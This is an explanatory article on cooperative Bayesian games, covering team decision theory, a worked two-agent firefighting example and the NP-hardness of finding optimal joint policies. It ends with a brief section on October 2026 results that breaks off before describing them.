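# Cooperative Bayesian Games: Team Decisions with Private Information and Their Exponential Cost

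## What a cooperative Bayesian game is, with a two-agent example

A cooperative Bayesian game is a mathematical model of a team decision. The members share one goal, each knows something the others do not, and all act at the same time without telling one another what they know. Solving the game means finding, before anyone acts, the set of rules, one for each member, that gives the team the highest expected payoff. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists have studied the model under several names: team decision problem, static team, identical-payoff Bayesian game and collaborative Bayesian game.

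*Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan, 2011) illustrates the problem with two firefighting agents. Three houses stand in a row, and both agents know that the middle one, house 2, is on fire. Neither knows whether the fire has spread to the neighbours. Agent 1 has an unreliable view of house 1 from a distance, and agent 2 has a similar view of house 3. If agent 1 thinks it sees flames at house 1, whether it should go there depends on whether agent 2 will stay and deal with house 2. That depends on what agent 2 sees at house 3, which agent 1 does not know. A radio would help, but according to the paper, limited bandwidth and the need to synchronise often make solutions based on communication brittle.

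### The parts of the model

The agents are numbered $1$ to $n$. Each agent $i$ has a finite set of actions, and a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ consists of one action per agent. Each agent also has a *type* $\theta_i$, the private information it holds when it acts. A *joint type* $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n)$ consists of one type per agent and is drawn with probability $\Pr(\theta)$. All agents know these probabilities, but each learns only its own type. The agents then act, and the team receives a payoff $u(\theta, a)$, which may depend on every agent's type and action.

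Each firefighter's type is what they observe, either flames or no flames. A type can also describe the agent itself. Oliehoek and colleagues mention a recruitment game in which an applicant's type is whether they are a hard worker.

Because an agent can let its action depend on its type, what it chooses is a *policy* $\beta_i$, a rule that assigns an action to each of its types. A *joint policy* $\beta$ consists of one policy per agent. If the joint type turns out to be $\theta$, the agents take the joint action $\beta(\theta) = (\beta_1(\theta_1), \dots, \beta_n(\theta_n))$. The *value* of a joint policy is the payoff the team can expect from it:

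$$V(\beta) = \sum_{\theta} \Pr(\theta)\, u(\theta, \beta(\theta)).$$

Each term of this sum belongs to one joint type. Its name is the *contribution* of that joint type,

$$C_\theta(a) = \Pr(\theta)\, u(\theta, a),$$

so the value of a joint policy is the sum of the contributions $C_\theta(\beta(\theta))$. The best joint policy is the one that makes this sum largest. The contributions cannot each go to their own maximum, because the same choice enters several of them. What agent 1 does on seeing flames counts in the case where agent 2 sees flames as well as in the case where it does not, and agent 1 must do the same thing in both.

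In a cooperative Bayesian game, no agent's action can change what another agent observes, which keeps the model simple. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) uses this condition to distinguish static team problems from dynamic ones, so a cooperative Bayesian game is static.

### What "cooperative" means

"Cooperative" here means only that the agents have identical payoffs, $u_1 = \dots = u_n = u$. In game theory the word more often refers to the theory of coalitions, in which agents with separate interests form groups, make binding agreements and decide how to divide what a group earns. That theory has its own Bayesian models, with similar names. In *Bayesian Coalitional Games*, Ieong and Shoham let agents hold different information about the state of the world and replace fixed payoffs with contracts. The survey *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) gives their conditions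 for a contract to lie in the core, which roughly means that no subgroup would do better by breaking away. A team with one payoff function has nothing to divide, so these models don't apply to it.

Identical payoffs also change what counts as a solution. When agents have different rewards, a joint policy that is better for one may be worse for another, so in general an analyst can look only for an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent wants to deviate alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that when agents share one reward, there is a best joint policy again, so the ordinary notion of an optimum applies.

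The model also assumes that the team plans together but acts separately. Oliehoek and colleagues have a central planner solve the game in advance and give each agent its own policy to execute. They consider this reasonable for teams that somebody designs. It also avoids a coordination problem that can remain even when every agent knows the best achievable value. A game can have two equally good joint policies, such as "both keep left" and "both keep right" for two people meeting in a corridor, and agents who each pick one on their own may end up with a bad mixture. A planner picks one for the whole team. Without a planner, the agents would need a convention or a history of repeated play to settle on the same one.

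Even with a central planner, the problem differs from that of a single decision maker. The planner chooses all the rules but does not know the types, and each rule may use only the type of the agent who follows it. Meshram (2021) remarks in *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* that if all the agents had the same observations, one could treat them as a single agent. With different observations there is no obvious way to do this. Saldi (2023) writes in *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* that standard tools of centralised decision theory, such as dynamic programming and linear programming, do not carry over directly because information is separated among the agents.

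### Origins

The economist Jacob Marschak introduced the theory of teams in the 1950s. His *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) presents the team as a particularly simple form of organisation and a first step in a scientific study of organisations, which he expected to proceed slowly. Radner and Marschak developed the mathematics in a 1955 discussion paper, *Team Decision Problems*. It appeared in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in 1962, and later writers usually cite it as Radner (1962).

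The economist Kenneth Arrow later explained Marschak's aim in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (1982). According to Arrow, the traditional account of how prices coordinate an economy assumed that information was costly to transmit, since otherwise there would be no reason to decentralise. Yet the procedures it recommended ended with the same allocation that full information would give. Marschak instead fixed in advance who knows what, and the team has to do as well as it can with that information.

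In Arrow's own example, each of several managers knows the stock of one resource and divides it between a joint product and a less valuable side use. Output of the joint product equals the smallest amount that any manager delivers, so anything the others deliver beyond that goes to waste. With full information, every manager would deliver exactly the smallest stock. When the stocks are independent and each manager knows only their own, the best policy is a common ceiling. Each manager delivers the whole stock if it is below the ceiling and the ceiling amount otherwise, so the search over all possible functions reduces to finding one number. Few team problems simplify this much, and Arrow warns that they are difficult to solve in general.

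The other half of the model comes from the theory of games between rivals. John Harsanyi wanted to analyse situations in which players do not know each other's payoffs, such as two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Firm 1 must form an expectation about firm 2's costs, then about what firm 2 expects firm 1's costs to be, and so on, seemingly without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by modelling the uncertainty as an imaginary lottery. Nature draws everything that is uncertain from one probability distribution that all players know, and each player then learns only part of the result, which determines the player's type. Players derive all their beliefs about the others, and about the others' beliefs, by conditioning this distribution on their own type.

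Harsanyi had to assume that the players' beliefs could all come from a single distribution, and he discussed at length cases where they could not. The assumption is easier to accept for a team, because the planner who writes the rules can supply the distribution. A cooperative Bayesian game combines Harsanyi's types with Marschak's common goal.

### Why randomizing does not help

A team cannot beat its best deterministic joint policy by randomizing. This holds whether each agent randomizes privately or all of them coordinate by watching the same coin, having agreed beforehand on what to do for heads and for tails. In poker or rock-paper-scissors, a player gains by being unpredictable, but a team has no opponent to mislead. The proof has two steps.

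Let $\omega$ be the outcome of the shared coin, or of any other shared random device that is independent of the types and of everything else that affects the payoff. It comes up with probability $\Phi(\omega)$. For each outcome the agents follow some joint policy $q^\omega$, which may itself involve private randomizing. The value of the whole scheme is then

$$V = \sum_{\omega} \Phi(\omega)\, V(q^\omega).$$

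This is an average, so it is never larger than the largest number in it. The team therefore loses nothing by ignoring the coin and always following the $q^\omega$ with the highest value.

The remaining case is private randomization. If everything is held fixed except how one agent acts at one of its types, the team's value is again an average, this time of the values it would get if the agent always took one particular action at that type. Having the agent always take the action with the highest value therefore does not lower the team's value. Repeating this for every type of every agent, one at a time, gives a deterministic joint policy after finitely many steps, and this policy is worth at least as much as the randomized scheme.

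Deshpande and Kulkarni (2022), in *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control*, prove the result in a geometric form, and Meshram states it as two propositions, one for private and one for common randomness. A planner therefore needs to search only the deterministic policies, and there are finitely many of these because there are finitely many types and actions.

The result requires the coin to be independent of the situation. Meshram distinguishes a coordinator, who only mixes the agents' actions and doesn't help the team, from a counsellor, who has seen the agents' observations and sends them all a message. The counsellor's message carries information, so it can raise the value. The result also requires that the planner be free to give different agents different rules. Suppose two agents must follow the same rule, have no information, and earn 1 only when they go to different houses.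 Every deterministic rule sends them to the same house and earns nothing, but if each agent tosses a private coin, they earn one half on average. The second step of the proof fails here because it changes one agent's rule without changing the other's.

Entanglement is another exception. Agents who share entangled particles can correlate their actions in ways that no shared coin allows, without communicating. Deshpande and Kulkarni study two agents who each receive a noisy reading of a hidden bit and whose actions combine into a joint estimate of it. Shared coins do not improve the estimate, but entanglement does, only when the readings are informative enough and neither agent's reading is too much better than the other's. The proof above treats the shared device as a list of outcomes that exist before the agents act. It does not cover entanglement because, by Bell's theorem, the results of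 measuring entangled particles do not always reduce to such a list.

### The best joint policy and the agent-by-agent optimum

A joint policy is an *agent-by-agent optimum* if no single agent can raise the value by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In the team literature, such a policy is called "person-by-person optimal". When all agents have identical payoffs, this condition is the same as Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the usual solution concept for games with types, because an agent that deviates gains exactly what the team gains.

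Every best joint policy is an agent-by-agent optimum, because if one agent could improve on it alone, the changed joint policy would have a higher value. Arrow uses this to derive the managers' ceiling rule by asking what one manager should do given the rules of all the others. The reasoning holds for any kind of policy, and *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures* (2026) applies it unchanged to pairs of quantum strategies.

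The converse is false. Suppose two firefighters with no private information can save either a large house, worth 2, or a small one, worth 1, but only if both go to the same house. If both plan to go to the small house, either one switching alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0, so they can improve the plan only by switching together. Going to the small house is therefore an agent-by-agent optimum, with half the value of the best plan. If the small house were worth 0.01, the fraction would be 1/200, and lower values can make it as small as one likes.

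The theorem of Oliehoek and colleagues that characterises the solution of a collaborative game equates "the" Bayesian Nash equilibrium with the joint policy of highest value, as if there were only one equilibrium. A game can have many equilibria, and the theorem holds for the best of them. The same article later makes this distinction when it describes a hill-climbing method that is guaranteed to find an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

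Radner's 1962 paper shows that if actions vary continuously and the cost function is smooth and strictly convex in them, a joint policy that no member can improve alone is also the best for the team. This guarantee does not extend to finite games, such as the choice between two houses, because their discrete actions lack that convexity.

### The firefighting problem in numbers

In the three-house game, house 2 is certainly burning, but the agents do not know whether its neighbours, houses 1 and 3, are burning too. The hidden state therefore has four possibilities: neither neighbour burns, only house 1 burns, only house 3 burns, or both do. Oliehoek and colleagues give these probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, so house 3 is slightly more likely to be on fire than house 1 (0.20 against 0.15).

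Each agent observes either flames (F) or no flames (N) at the neighbouring house on its side, and this observation is correct with probability 0.9. Given the state, the two agents' errors are independent. For example, if only house 1 is burning, both observations are correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, in which case agent 1 sees flames and agent 2 does not. Joint types list agent 1's observation first.

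| Hidden state | Probability | F, F | F, N | N, F | N, N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither neighbour burns | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Only house 1 burns | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Only house 3 burns | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Both burn | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Overall probability of the joint type | | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

The last row is the distribution $\Pr(\theta)$ that the game needs. Each entry weights the column above it by the probabilities of the states.

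Agent 1 can fight the fire at house 1 or house 2 (H1 or H2), and agent 2 at house 2 or house 3 (H2 or H3). One agent at a burning house earns the team 2. If house 2 is burning and both agents go there, the team earns 3, so the second agent adds only 1. An agent at a house that is not burning earns nothing.

| Hidden state | H1, H2 | H1, H3 | H2, H2 | H2, H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither neighbour burns | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
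| Only house 1 burns | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Only house 3 burns | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Both burn | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

These payoffs depend on the state, but a Bayesian game needs payoffs that depend on the joint type. Bayes' rule supplies the link. It gives the probability of each state once the joint type is fixed, and the payoff for the joint type is the average over states with those probabilities:

$$u(\theta, a) = \sum_{s} \Pr(s \mid \theta)\, u(s, a), \qquad \Pr(s \mid \theta) = \frac{\Pr(s)\Pr(\theta \mid s)}{\Pr(\theta)}.$$

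When both agents see flames, the products $\Pr(s)\Pr(\theta \mid s)$ for the four states are 0.007, 0.009, 0.0135 and 0.0405, which add up to 0.07. Dividing each by 0.07 gives probabilities of about 10, 13, 19 and 58 per cent. If agent 1 goes to house 1 and agent 2 to house 3, the payoffs in the four states are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the expected payoff is 2.957. Multiplying this by 0.07, the probability of the joint type, gives a contribution of 0.207. The division and multiplication by 0.07 cancel, so the contribution also equals $\sum_s \Pr(s)\Pr(\theta \mid s)\,u(s,a)$. Repeating the calculation for every joint type and joint action gives the complete game.

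| Joint type | H1, H2 | H1, H3 | H2, H2 | H2, H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, F | 0.239 | 0.207 | 0.210 | 0.248 |
| F, N | 0.471 | 0.183 | 0.450 | 0.312 |
| N, F | 0.391 | 0.263 | 0.570 | 0.632 |
| N, N | 1.199 | 0.047 | 1.770 | 1.208 |

Sixteen numbers describe this game, a count that grows exponentially with the number of agents. The value of a joint policy is the sum of four entries, one from each row, for the joint action the policy prescribes there. Each agent has two types and two actions, so it has four policies, and there are sixteen joint policies. Only four of these are serious candidates, because in the other twelve at least one agent leaves house 2 when it has seen no flames, and none of those has a value above 2.40.

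| Joint policy | F, F | F, N | N, F | N, N | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always stay at house 2 | 0.210 | 0.450 | 0.570 | 1.770 | 3.00 |
| Only agent 1 goes where it sees flames | 0.239 | 0.471 | 0.570 | 1.770 | 3.05 |
| Both go where they see flames | 0.207 | 0.471 | 0.632 | 1.770 | 3.08 |
| Only agent 2 goes where it sees flames | 0.248 | 0.450 | 0.632 | 1.770 | 3.10 |

In the best joint policy, agent 2 goes to house 3 when it sees flames there, and agent 1 stays at house 2 whatever it sees.

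Under the best plan, agent 1 disregards its observation, even though it is 90 per cent reliable, because agent 2 sometimes leaves house 2. On seeing flames, agent 1 can conclude that house 1 is burning with a probability of about 61 per cent. If agent 2 were certain to stay at house 2, agent 1 should go to house 1, since it would lose the 1 that a second agent adds at house 2 and gain 2 × 0.61, or about 1.23. When agent 2 leaves, however, agent 1 is alone at a house that is certainly burning, where its work earns 2. At house 1 it could earn at most 2, and only if the flames are real. Leaving can therefore be better only when agent 2 stays, and agent 1 cannot tell when that is.

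Given that agent 1 sees flames, agent 2 sees flames too with probability 0.07/0.22, or 32 per cent. If it does, agent 1's departure lowers the team's payoff by 0.586 on average; in the other 68 per cent of cases, it raises the payoff by 0.14. Weighted by these probabilities, the loss outweighs the gain. Agent 1 would be right to go only if the chance that agent 2 had also seen flames were below about 19 per cent.

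One agent should therefore stay at house 2, while the other can act on what it sees. Agent 2 is the better choice for the second role because house 3 is more likely to burn. Agent 2 sees flames more often than agent 1 does, and the flames it sees are more often real (69 per cent of the time against 61). Letting only agent 2 act on what it sees raises the value by 0.10 over staying put, compared with 0.05 for only agent 1. Deshpande and Kulkarni find something similar in their estimation problem, where the best deterministic plan has the agent with the less reliable reading ignore it. In the firefighting game, both observations are equally reliable, and the agents differ only in how likely their houses are to burn.

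If the agents could pool their observations before acting, they could choose the best joint action separately for each row of the table of contributions. The value would be 0.248 + 0.471 + 0.632 + 1.770 = 3.121. The whole improvement over 3.10 comes from the case where agent 1 sees flames and agent 2 does not. With pooled information, agent 1 would go to house 1 in that case and stay when both see flames. Removing the noise from the observations would help this team more than communication would. A team that sees nothing can expect 3.00, and one that knows the true state can expect 3.30. Private observations provide 0.10 of that 0.30 difference, pooling adds 0.021, and the remaining 0.179 is lost to noise.

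### Common modelling mistakes

A planner who takes the maximum of each row would wrongly report the pooled value of 3.121 as the value of the game. The row maxima require agent 1 to leave in one case and stay in another that it cannot distinguish from the first. This violates what Arrow calls informational feasibility, the requirement that a decision depend only on what the decision maker knows. The row maxima still give an upper bound on what any joint policy can achieve.

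Another error is to plan for each agent as if the others will stay where they are. If agent 2 stays at house 2, agent 1 does better by going to visible flames than by staying. The same is true for agent 2 if agent 1 stays. Both calculations are correct, but combining them gives the plan in which both agents go to visible flames, which is worth 3.08.

Planners can reach the same inferior plan if they treat the most likely state as certain. When agent 1 sees flames and agent 2 does not, the most likely state is that only house 1 burns, with a probability of 54 per cent. If planners assume this state, the gain from sending agent 1 to house 1 is 1, whereas the true average gain is 0.14. If they do this for all four joint types, the plan in which both agents react appears to be the best, with a value of 3.41, but its actual value is still 3.08. Averaging payoffs over the states, as Bayes' rule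 requires, avoids this error with little extra computation.

Probably the most common simplification is to treat the types as independent. *Exploiting Structure in Cooperative Bayesian Games* (Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan, 2012) describes this as a typical assumption for games with many agents, because a product of individual probabilities takes far less space to store than a table of joint ones. In the firefighting problem the types are not independent, because the fires are correlated, even though the agents' errors are independent given the state. House 3 burns in 20 per cent of all cases but in a third of those in which house 1 burns, so an agent that sees flames should raise its estimate of the chance that the other sees them too. For agent 1 that chance is 32 per cent, but it would be 26 per cent if the types were independent. A planner who wrongly assumes independence but keeps the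 correct payoffs still chooses the right plan, because 26 per cent is above the threshold of about 19. However, the plan's apparent margin over the one in which both agents react shrinks from 0.020 to 0.011, and in a game with a threshold of 30 per cent the same error would send agent 1 to the wrong house.

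## How much space and time a game needs

The firefighting game has sixteen payoff entries and sixteen joint policies. The number of entries determines how much space the game takes up, and the number of joint policies determines how long a planner needs to compare them all. The two numbers are equal here only because each agent has two types and two actions, and in larger games they differ widely.

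### Counting entries and policies

Suppose each of $n$ agents has $A$ actions and $T$ types. There are $T^n$ joint types and $A^n$ joint actions, and the payoff table has one entry for every combination of the two, or $(A\,T)^n$ in total. A policy assigns an action to each type, so a single agent has $A^T$ policies and the team has $(A^T)^n = A^{Tn}$ joint policies. With three actions and three types per agent, the table has $9^n$ entries and the team has $27^n$ joint policies.

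| Agents | Payoff entries | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 729 |
| 5 | 59,049 | about 14 million |
| 10 | about 3.5 billion | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 20 | about 10¹⁹ | about 4 × 10²⁸ |

At eight bytes per entry, the table takes less than half a megabyte for five agents and 28 gigabytes for ten, which a large workstation can hold. For twenty agents, the table would fill about a hundred million one-terabyte disks.

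Comparing all the joint policies takes longer than you would expect from the last column, because the value of each one is a sum of $T^n$ contributions. A machine that does a billion additions per second would need a few seconds for five agents (about 3.5 billion additions) and nearly 400 years for ten (about 10¹⁹).

The number of agents is in the exponent of both formulas, but the number of types is in the exponent of only the second. The effect of types is easier to see with a fixed team of two agents, each with three actions.

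| Types per agent | Payoff entries | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 729 |
| 10 | 900 | about 3.5 billion |
| 20 | 3,600 | about 10¹⁹ |
| 50 | 22,500 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

Increasing the number of types from 10 to 20 quadruples the size of the table but squares the number of joint policies. A game that fits on a few sheets of paper can therefore have more joint policies than any computer could list.

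Large type sets arise easily, because a type may be a list of observations. Oliehoek and colleagues describe a larger firefighting problem in which each agent observes several nearby houses and sees flames or no flames at each. An agent that watches $m$ houses has $2^m$ types. With five houses and two actions, one agent has 32 types and about 4.3 billion policies. A sixth house raises the number of policies to about 2 × 10¹⁹.

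### Why removing the types makes the table larger

A common way to solve a Bayesian game is to convert it into an ordinary game without types. Each policy in the Bayesian game becomes an action in the new game, and the payoff of a joint action is the value of the corresponding joint policy. In a team problem, the best joint policy is the one with the highest payoff, so one pass through the new game's payoff table is enough to find it.

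The new table has $A^{Tn}$ entries, one per joint policy. For five agents with three actions and three types each, the conversion increases the table from 59,049 entries to about 14 million, a factor of 243. In general the factor is $(A^{T-1}/T)^n$, which equals 1 in the firefighting game and exceeds 1 once the agents have a third action or a third type. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that the procedure amounts to brute-force evaluation of every joint policy. The conversion does not reduce this work, which is now done when writing the table instead of during the search.

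The extra entries contain no new information, because each is a sum of contributions from the old table, and each contribution appears in many sums. In the firefighting game, the contribution of 1.770 for both agents staying when neither sees flames is part of the value of four joint policies. A conversion that treats each combination of an agent and a type as a separate player also produces $A^{Tn}$ entries, since it has $Tn$ players with $A$ actions each. Both conversions hide that each contribution depends on only a few choices. Methods that split the expected payoff by joint type use this structure.

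### Reading the table

Some of this computation is unavoidable. Suppose every joint type in a game has positive probability and every payoff is 0, and a method correctly reports a best value of 0 but leaves one entry of the payoff table unread. If that entry is changed to 1, the best value becomes positive, because some joint policy takes the entry's joint action at its joint type. The method still reports 0, because the numbers it reads are the same. A correct method must therefore read all $(AT)^n$ entries of such a game.

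This argument assumes that the planner knows nothing about the table in advance. If the planner knows that the payoff is a sum of parts that each involve only a few agents, a much shorter list of numbers determines the table. The probabilities must also have a short description. In *Exploiting Structure in Cooperative Bayesian Games*, Oliehoek and colleagues call this a minimal assumption, since nobody can hope to solve a game efficiently if they cannot write it down efficiently.

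Some teams can find their best plan just by reading the table. If the agents have no private information, the best joint action is the largest entry, and if every agent sees the whole joint type, the best plan takes the largest entry in each row. The remaining question is whether a team with private information can also be solved in time that grows as a fixed power of the size of its table. For two agents with 50 types each, that would mean a number of steps such as the square or cube of 22,500, instead of 5 × 10⁴⁷.

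### Two agents are enough to make the problem hard

Computer scientists usually count a method as efficient if its running time is at most a fixed power of the length of the input, which they call polynomial time. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which somebody can verify a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. "Is there a joint policy worth at least $K$?" is such a question, because anyone who sees the policy can add up its contributions. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every question in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

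Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, proved that finding the best joint policy is NP-hard for two agents, even if each has only two actions and every cost is either 0 or 1. This holds only if the number of types can grow. With two agents and a fixed number of types $T$, there are $A^{2T}$ joint policies, which is a fixed power of $A$, so enumerating them takes polynomial time.

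The proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans uses a detection problem. Two sensors each receive a reading and send one bit to a central processor, which declares that an event has occurred if both bits are 1. The task is to choose rules for the sensors that minimize the probability of a wrong declaration. Tsitsiklis and Athans show that choosing these rules is hard even when a single observer with both readings would never make a mistake, so noise is not the cause of the difficulty.

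They also consider a simpler goal. Each joint type has a set of acceptable joint actions, and the team wants policies that always produce an acceptable one. A plan either works every time or fails, so there is nothing to optimise. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis settled the two-agent case in 1982 in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, and the 1985 paper added teams of three or more.

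| Agents | Actions | Deciding whether a perfect plan exists | Finding the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 2 | linear time | NP-hard |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| 3 or more | 2 each | NP-complete | NP-hard |

The firefighting game shows why the problem is easy when each agent has two actions. Suppose only the row maxima, which together give the pooled value of 3.121, are acceptable. Agent 1 would then have to both leave and stay when it sees flames, so no perfect plan exists. The planner therefore knows that the value is below 3.121 without evaluating any policy.

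This kind of reasoning always works with two actions. Ruling out one leaves only the other, so a choice for one type forces choices for others, and the planner can follow the chain until it forces no new choices or reaches a contradiction. With three actions, the chain branches because ruling out one still leaves two possibilities.

Finding the best plan can be hard even when it is easy to check whether a perfect one exists. The same is true of a problem in logic. Given a list of conditions of the form "this or that", it is easy to check whether all of them can hold at once, but finding the largest number that can hold together is NP-hard. Tsitsiklis and Athans derive their result for two actions from this second problem.

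It also follows, they argue, that a convenient test for the best plan is unlikely to exist. If the best plan must satisfy some condition, either very many other plans satisfy it too, or plans that satisfy it are hard to find. Very many plans satisfy the condition for an agent-by-agent optimum. They are comparatively easy to find by improving one agent's policy at a time, but no simple criterion identifies the best among them.

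### When the agents' information is related

In the hardest cases, knowing one agent's type reveals little about the other's. Finding a perfect plan, the problem in the two papers, becomes easier if observing one type rules out most of the other agent's. Tsitsiklis and Athans count how many of the other agent's types remain possible. If each agent has at most two left to consider, the possible joint types form chains and closed loops, and a planner can work along them in polynomial time however many actions there are. The problem is NP-complete again if agent 1 has three actions and up to three types of agent 2 to consider, while agent 2 has two actions and up to two types of agent 1 to consider.

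In a more natural easy case, both agents measure the same quantity with bounded error. If their readings never differ by more than a fixed amount $D$, the planner can go through the readings in order and remember only the choices made for the last few. The running time is polynomial in the number of readings but exponential in $D$.

Independence can also help, but only when the payoff is simple. In the detection problem, suppose the sensors' errors are independent given whether the event has occurred. Each sensor should then rank its readings by how strongly they point to the event and send a 1 for all readings beyond some cut-off. With 20 possible readings, each sensor has 21 possible cut-offs, so there are 441 pairs of rules to compare instead of about a trillion.

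A game can be hard even when its types are independent. *Non-signaling Approximations of Stochastic Team Problems* (Saldi, Karıksız and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard device that turns any finite team problem into one with independent types. In a one-shot game, the device makes all joint types equally likely and multiplies each payoff by $T^n \Pr(\theta)$ to compensate. In the firefighting game, every joint type then has probability 1/4, and the payoff for both agents staying when neither sees flames rises from 3 to 7.08. The contributions do not change, so every plan keeps its value. A polynomial-time method for all games with independent types could therefore solve any game in polynomial time once the game is converted this way.

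Communication would remove the difficulty, since a team that pools its types only has to find the maximum of each row. Tsitsiklis and Athans suggest that messages may be worthwhile even when they do not improve decisions, because they spare the planner a hard computation. But minimising communication is also hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove that finding the smallest number of bits with which two agents can compute a given function together is NP-complete.

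### A proof by graph colouring

If each agent may have three actions, a short proof shows that two-agent games are hard. It starts from a standard NP-complete problem, deciding whether a graph is 3-colourable. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. It is 3-colourable if each vertex can be given one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

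Any graph with $N$ vertices and $M$ edges can be turned into a game for two agents. Each agent's type is a vertex, and its action is to name one of three colours. The team earns 1 if the agents receive the same vertex and name the same colour, or if they receive adjacent vertices and name different colours. Otherwise it earns 0. There are $N$ joint types with the same vertex twice and $2M$ with adjacent vertices, since either agent may receive either end of an edge. All $N + 2M$ are equally likely, and no other joint type occurs.

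If the graph is 3-colourable, both agents can follow the same valid colouring. They then succeed at every joint type, so the value is 1.

Conversely, suppose some joint policy has value 1, so it succeeds at every joint type that can occur. When both agents receive vertex $v$, they name the same colour, so $\beta_1(v) = \beta_2(v)$ for every $v$, and the two policies are the same colouring. When they receive adjacent vertices $v$ and $w$, they name different colours, so $\beta_1(v) \neq \beta_2(w) = \beta_1(w)$. The colouring therefore gives different colours to the ends of every edge, so it is valid.

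The value is 1 exactly when the graph is 3-colourable. The payoff table has $(3N)^2$ entries, and a computer can write it out in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for two-agent games would therefore decide 3-colourability and every other problem in NP in polynomial time.

Four vertices that are all joined to one another need four colours, so they have no three-colouring. The game on this graph has 16 joint types. If both agents use the same colouring, in which only one pair of neighbours shares a colour, they fail in the 2 joint types where each receives a different vertex of that pair. No joint policy does better, so the value is 14/16, or 0.875. The pooled value is 1, as it is for every graph, because agents who know both vertices can always name suitable colours. For a graph of 100 vertices, the table has 90,000 entries and there are about 10⁹⁵ joint policies.

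### Two-prover games and approximation

Complexity theorists call games of this kind two-prover games. A referee draws two questions from a known distribution and sends one to each of two provers, who cannot communicate. Each sends back an answer, and the referee accepts or rejects according to a fixed rule. The provers want the referee to accept as often as possible. This is a cooperative Bayesian game in which the questions are types, the answers are actions and every payoff is 0 or 1.

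In the colouring game, two provers claim that a graph is 3-colourable, and the referee tests the claim by questioning them separately. The test depends on this separation, because a single prover who saw both questions could pass it for any graph.

The connection matters because complexity theorists have studied in detail how well anyone can approximate the value of such games. The colouring proof by itself implies almost nothing about approximation. If a graph is not 3-colourable, the proof shows only that the team fails at at least one joint type, so the value is at most $1 - 1/(N+2M)$. This bound is very close to 1 for a large graph, so achieving 99 per cent of the best value might still be easy.

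Two theorems from the 1990s rule this out in general. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem gives a way to translate any question in NP into a two-agent game whose value is 1 if the answer is yes and below a fixed number less than 1 if the answer is no. This number doesn't depend on the size of the game. The parallel repetition theorem gives a way to lower it. The referee sends each agent $k$ questions at once, and the team scores 1 only if all $k$ pairs of answers pass. A game with value 1 keeps that value, while the value of any other game falls exponentially towards 0 as $k$ grows. It may fall more slowly than the $k$-th power of the original value, because agents can coordinate their mistakes across the questions.

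Together the theorems imply that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value in every two-agent game. The games used to prove this need more actions as the fraction shrinks. When the number of actions is fixed and payoffs are never negative, some guarantee is always available. If every agent picks an action at random, the team chooses the best joint action for each joint type with probability $1/A^n$, so on average it earns at least that share of the pooled value. Because randomizing does not help, some deterministic plan does at least as well, and a planner can find one by fixing the actions one at a time. For two agents with three actions each, this guarantees only a ninth of the best value.

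All these results concern the worst case. Tsitsiklis and Athans concede that a method's average performance may matter more in practice, but add that it is hard to analyse. Even though the general problem is NP-hard, a particular game, or a whole family of games with useful structure, may still be easy to solve.

A shorter description does not by itself make a game easier to solve either. A colouring game on a graph with $2^m$ vertices can be specified by a short program that computes whether two given vertices are adjacent. The policies are still enormous, and deciding whether the value is 1 is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. No polynomial-time method exists for this, whether or not P equals NP. In 1991 Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that two-prover protocols can verify every problem in this class, a result that *The Complexity of Decentralized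 Control of Markov Decision Processes* cites in its study of teams that act over many steps.

A planner can also find an upper bound on the value by allowing the agents to do more than they really can. Saldi and colleagues consider "non-signalling" behaviour, which includes every random pattern of joint actions in which no agent's own behaviour depends on another agent's type. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the best such pattern efficiently, but the resulting bound is useless for the colouring game. The agents could name the same random colour when their vertices are the same and a random pair of different colours when their vertices are adjacent. Each agent would then name all three colours equally often whatever the other's vertex, so the pattern is non-signalling, and it earns 1 on every graph.

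Saldi and colleagues tighten the bound by adding copies of the agents and requiring the pattern to extend to all of them. With enough copies, the bound comes as close as desired to the true value. The linear program grows with each added copy, so this method still requires an exponential amount of computation.

### What changed in October 2026

Two results from October 2026 affect what researchers can say about the difficulty of these games. The games remain NP-hard, since translations such as the colouring proof establish this without any unproved assumption. Whether NP-hard problems lack polynomial-time methods depends on whether P ≠ NP, which remains open.

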